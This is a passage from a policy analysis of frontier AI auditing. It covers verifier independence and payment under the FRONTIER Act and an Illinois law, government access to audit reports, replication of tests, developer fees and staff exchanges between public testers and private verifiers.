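The shortage should ease as more people are trained and as large firms such as Accenture move staff from other kinds of auditing. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures takes people who can read records and interview staff, and there are many of those, but judging whether a model is safe takes evaluators. Illinois will therefore probably draw fewer people away from governments than the FRONTIER Act would, but governments will also learn less from its audits.

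### Who pays, and will legislators stop there?

The FRONTIER Act addresses some of the problems of auditors who depend on the companies they audit. It would bar developers from making payment for the yearly audits depend on the result. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and officials would write rules on conflicts of interest. However, each developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform, and the bill itself wouldn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier.

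There are so few very large developers that losing one as a client could seriously hurt a verifier. A verifier with two clients of equal size would risk half its income by offending either. It could also lose its licence for approving a dangerous model, but only if someone noticed. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects verifiers from almost all claims over catastrophic harm. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, since a firm of 50 people could not pay for a catastrophe and might otherwise refuse the work. But this protection leaves government supervision as the main check on careless verifiers.

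Private auditors can rely on donors instead of developers for funding. METR, for example, takes no payment from Anthropic. It raised $71 million in commitments over six months, which would cover the salaries of all 125 verifiers in the example for about 20 months, even at double the public rate. But donors may not want to pay indefinitely for something that profitable companies could afford.

The fear that legislators will stop once they have required audits is harder to test. Illinois had no comparable testing body to cut. In Congress, the main sponsor of private verification also wants a permanent public testing centre, which counts against Leicht's prediction of complacency. The FRONTIER Act would also require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. But no similar report would cover whether the government has enough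 testers to supervise the private market. If money were short, the law would guarantee work for the verifiers but not for the public testers.

### Designing audits to build public capacity

Sending auditors' full reports to the regulator is the easiest improvement. It gives the government access to what auditors learn about dangerous models, and gives public testers a list of weaknesses to look for. The FRONTIER Act already does this for verifiers' reports. The main difficulty is understanding the reports, since an official without technical training may learn little from 200 pages of test results. The regulator would also hold secrets that hackers want, so it would need good security.

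Public testers also need a legal right to see the models, which would remove the hold-up problem that comes with voluntary access. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a company's systems and staff, and let officials see the verifiers' reports and supporting material, but it would give officials no general right to test the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents for going further. Such a right would be harder to get through Congress and would give more people access to valuable secrets. Companies that now volunteer information might also start to share only what the law required.

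With access, a government could repeat some of the auditors' tests. This would guard against complacency, because officials would learn whether reassuring results are true and their own staff would stay in practice. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but a licensed verifier would do it. Government testers should do at least some of this work themselves. Five developers would produce about ten reports a year. If the government repeated a random fifth of these, a company that submitted two misleading reports would have a 64 percent chance that neither was checked. Repeating a few tests from every report would be a better use of the same staff. This would still need expensive computing power, and a weak repeat could wrongly clear a dangerous model.

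The money could come from fees that developers pay into a public fund. The fees would give the public laboratory an income that did not rise and fall with each year's budget, and if the fund also paid the auditors, they would depend less on their clients. The FRONTIER Act includes a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering developers. A fee of $10 million from each of five developers would raise $50 million, five times the American testing centre's present budget, and would cost the smallest developer about 0.3 percent of its yearly AI spending. Congress might then cut its own contribution. To prevent this in drug review, the law on drug-review fees requires Congress to keep up public spending. The fund would also lose a fifth of its income if one of the five developers left the market, and companies might expect a say in how the regulator used their money.

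If the state assigned the auditors, developers could not shop for a lenient one, and legislators would be less likely to relax because of flattering reports. Gujarat's reform randomly assigned auditors to hundreds of factories. That would be difficult in frontier AI, where there might be three qualified verifiers for five developers, and each might understand some models better than others. A verifier that moved between developers would also carry one company's secrets to its rivals. Officials could instead choose a verifier for each company for a fixed term, perhaps two years, and let the company object only on grounds such as a conflict of interest. The officials would need enough expertise to choose well.

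Staff exchanges would address the shortage of people most directly. A public tester could spend six months with a private verifier and gain experience with a company's internal systems, while the verifier's staff could learn how the government tests for dangers that involve classified knowledge. The risk is that people go easy on former colleagues, though exchanges with verifiers carry less of this risk than exchanges with developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction, but in a workforce of a few hundred, strict waiting periods would keep some of the best people out of jobs they are qualified for. Some public testers would also be tempted to stay with the verifier for the higher pay, so a government might reasonably ask them to commit to a year of work after they return.
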